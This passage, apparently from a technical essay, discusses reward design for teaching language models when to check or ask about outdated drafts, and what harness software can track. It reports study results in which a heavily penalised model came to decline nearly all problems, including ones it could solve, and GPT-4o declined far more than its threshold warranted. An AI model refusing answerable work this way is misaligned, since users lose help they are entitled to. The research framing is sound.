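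| Use the clue, and guess if there isn't one | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Use the clue, and check if there isn't one | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The last-mention shortcut scores worst, and checking only where necessary scores best. But if the model can answer after checking, always checking would score 0.8 and the best strategy only 0.9, which is a small difference to learn from. A better reward would then subtract 0.5 for needless checks and nothing for necessary ones, so always checking would average 0.75, compared with 1 for the best strategy.

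Other work supports penalising only avoidable checks. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that penalising searches only on questions that didn't need them improved the balance between accuracy and searching, and warns that penalising every search can suppress necessary ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) likewise penalises only unnecessary calls, and *LocalAgent* (2026) rewards checking on cases that need it and restraint on the others. These methods concern search and images, and they need a label showing whether each case requires a check. With matched drafts, the designer knows the label because they added or removed the clue.

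The reward can also encourage better questions. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that declines an unanswerable question earns a reward of 0.3, plus another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. For the two notes, "Is the timeout 30 or 60 seconds?" should earn more than "Which version is current?"

A harsh penalty can train a model to stop answering. In a test reported in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model could answer a school maths problem or say "I don't know". Before training, about 70% of its answers were right. The model was then trained with a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. In both runs, it came to decline at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight earlier attempts. Its accuracy had risen only to 77% and 80%, so answering lost points on average, and it stopped answering before it had learned which problems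 it could solve. With a threshold of about 75%, it still answered 94% of new problems. It would therefore be sensible to start with a penalty of −2 and raise it only once the model uses the clues well.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a well-chosen reward still doesn't give the model an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Telling a model which threshold to use is also unreliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a result in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although the threshold was only 10%. Training for drafts should therefore also include measuring how often the model is right at 60% or 90% confidence.

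### What each approach can't cover

Training cannot teach a model to detect a change that left no trace in its context, or to tell a lost request from a slow one when the two look identical, as they did in LIMBO. Repairing a model's attention, as Guo and colleagues did, also requires software that already tracks which value is current.

Software needs to recognise which texts belong together. File paths usually make this easy, but statements in prose don't have paths. When later statements in StaleBench used a short form of a name, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the score of memory software that looked for the exact name fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. A program that matched similar spellings scored 71.4%.

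Pasted drafts are harder still. The harness records who pasted the text and when, but not when it was written. It can compare the text with its saved versions. An exact match identifies the version, and a text that differs from version 5 in one sentence is probably an edited copy of it. But if the agent has since produced version 6, the comparison doesn't show whether the user rejected the newer changes or never saw them. The harness should label the text "pasted at 10:00, date of writing unknown, closest to version 5" and let the model look for the answer in the user's request or ask the user.

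Some rules also require interpreting what someone wrote. Suppose a team's rule is that the last draft the client approved is in force. Software can put the client's messages in order, but it can't easily decide whether "looks fine apart from the date" counts as approval. A model can interpret the message, and the harness can then save the interpretation with the client's exact words and the version they refer to. A later session would see "version 8, approved except for the date" and could check that interpretation against the quotation.
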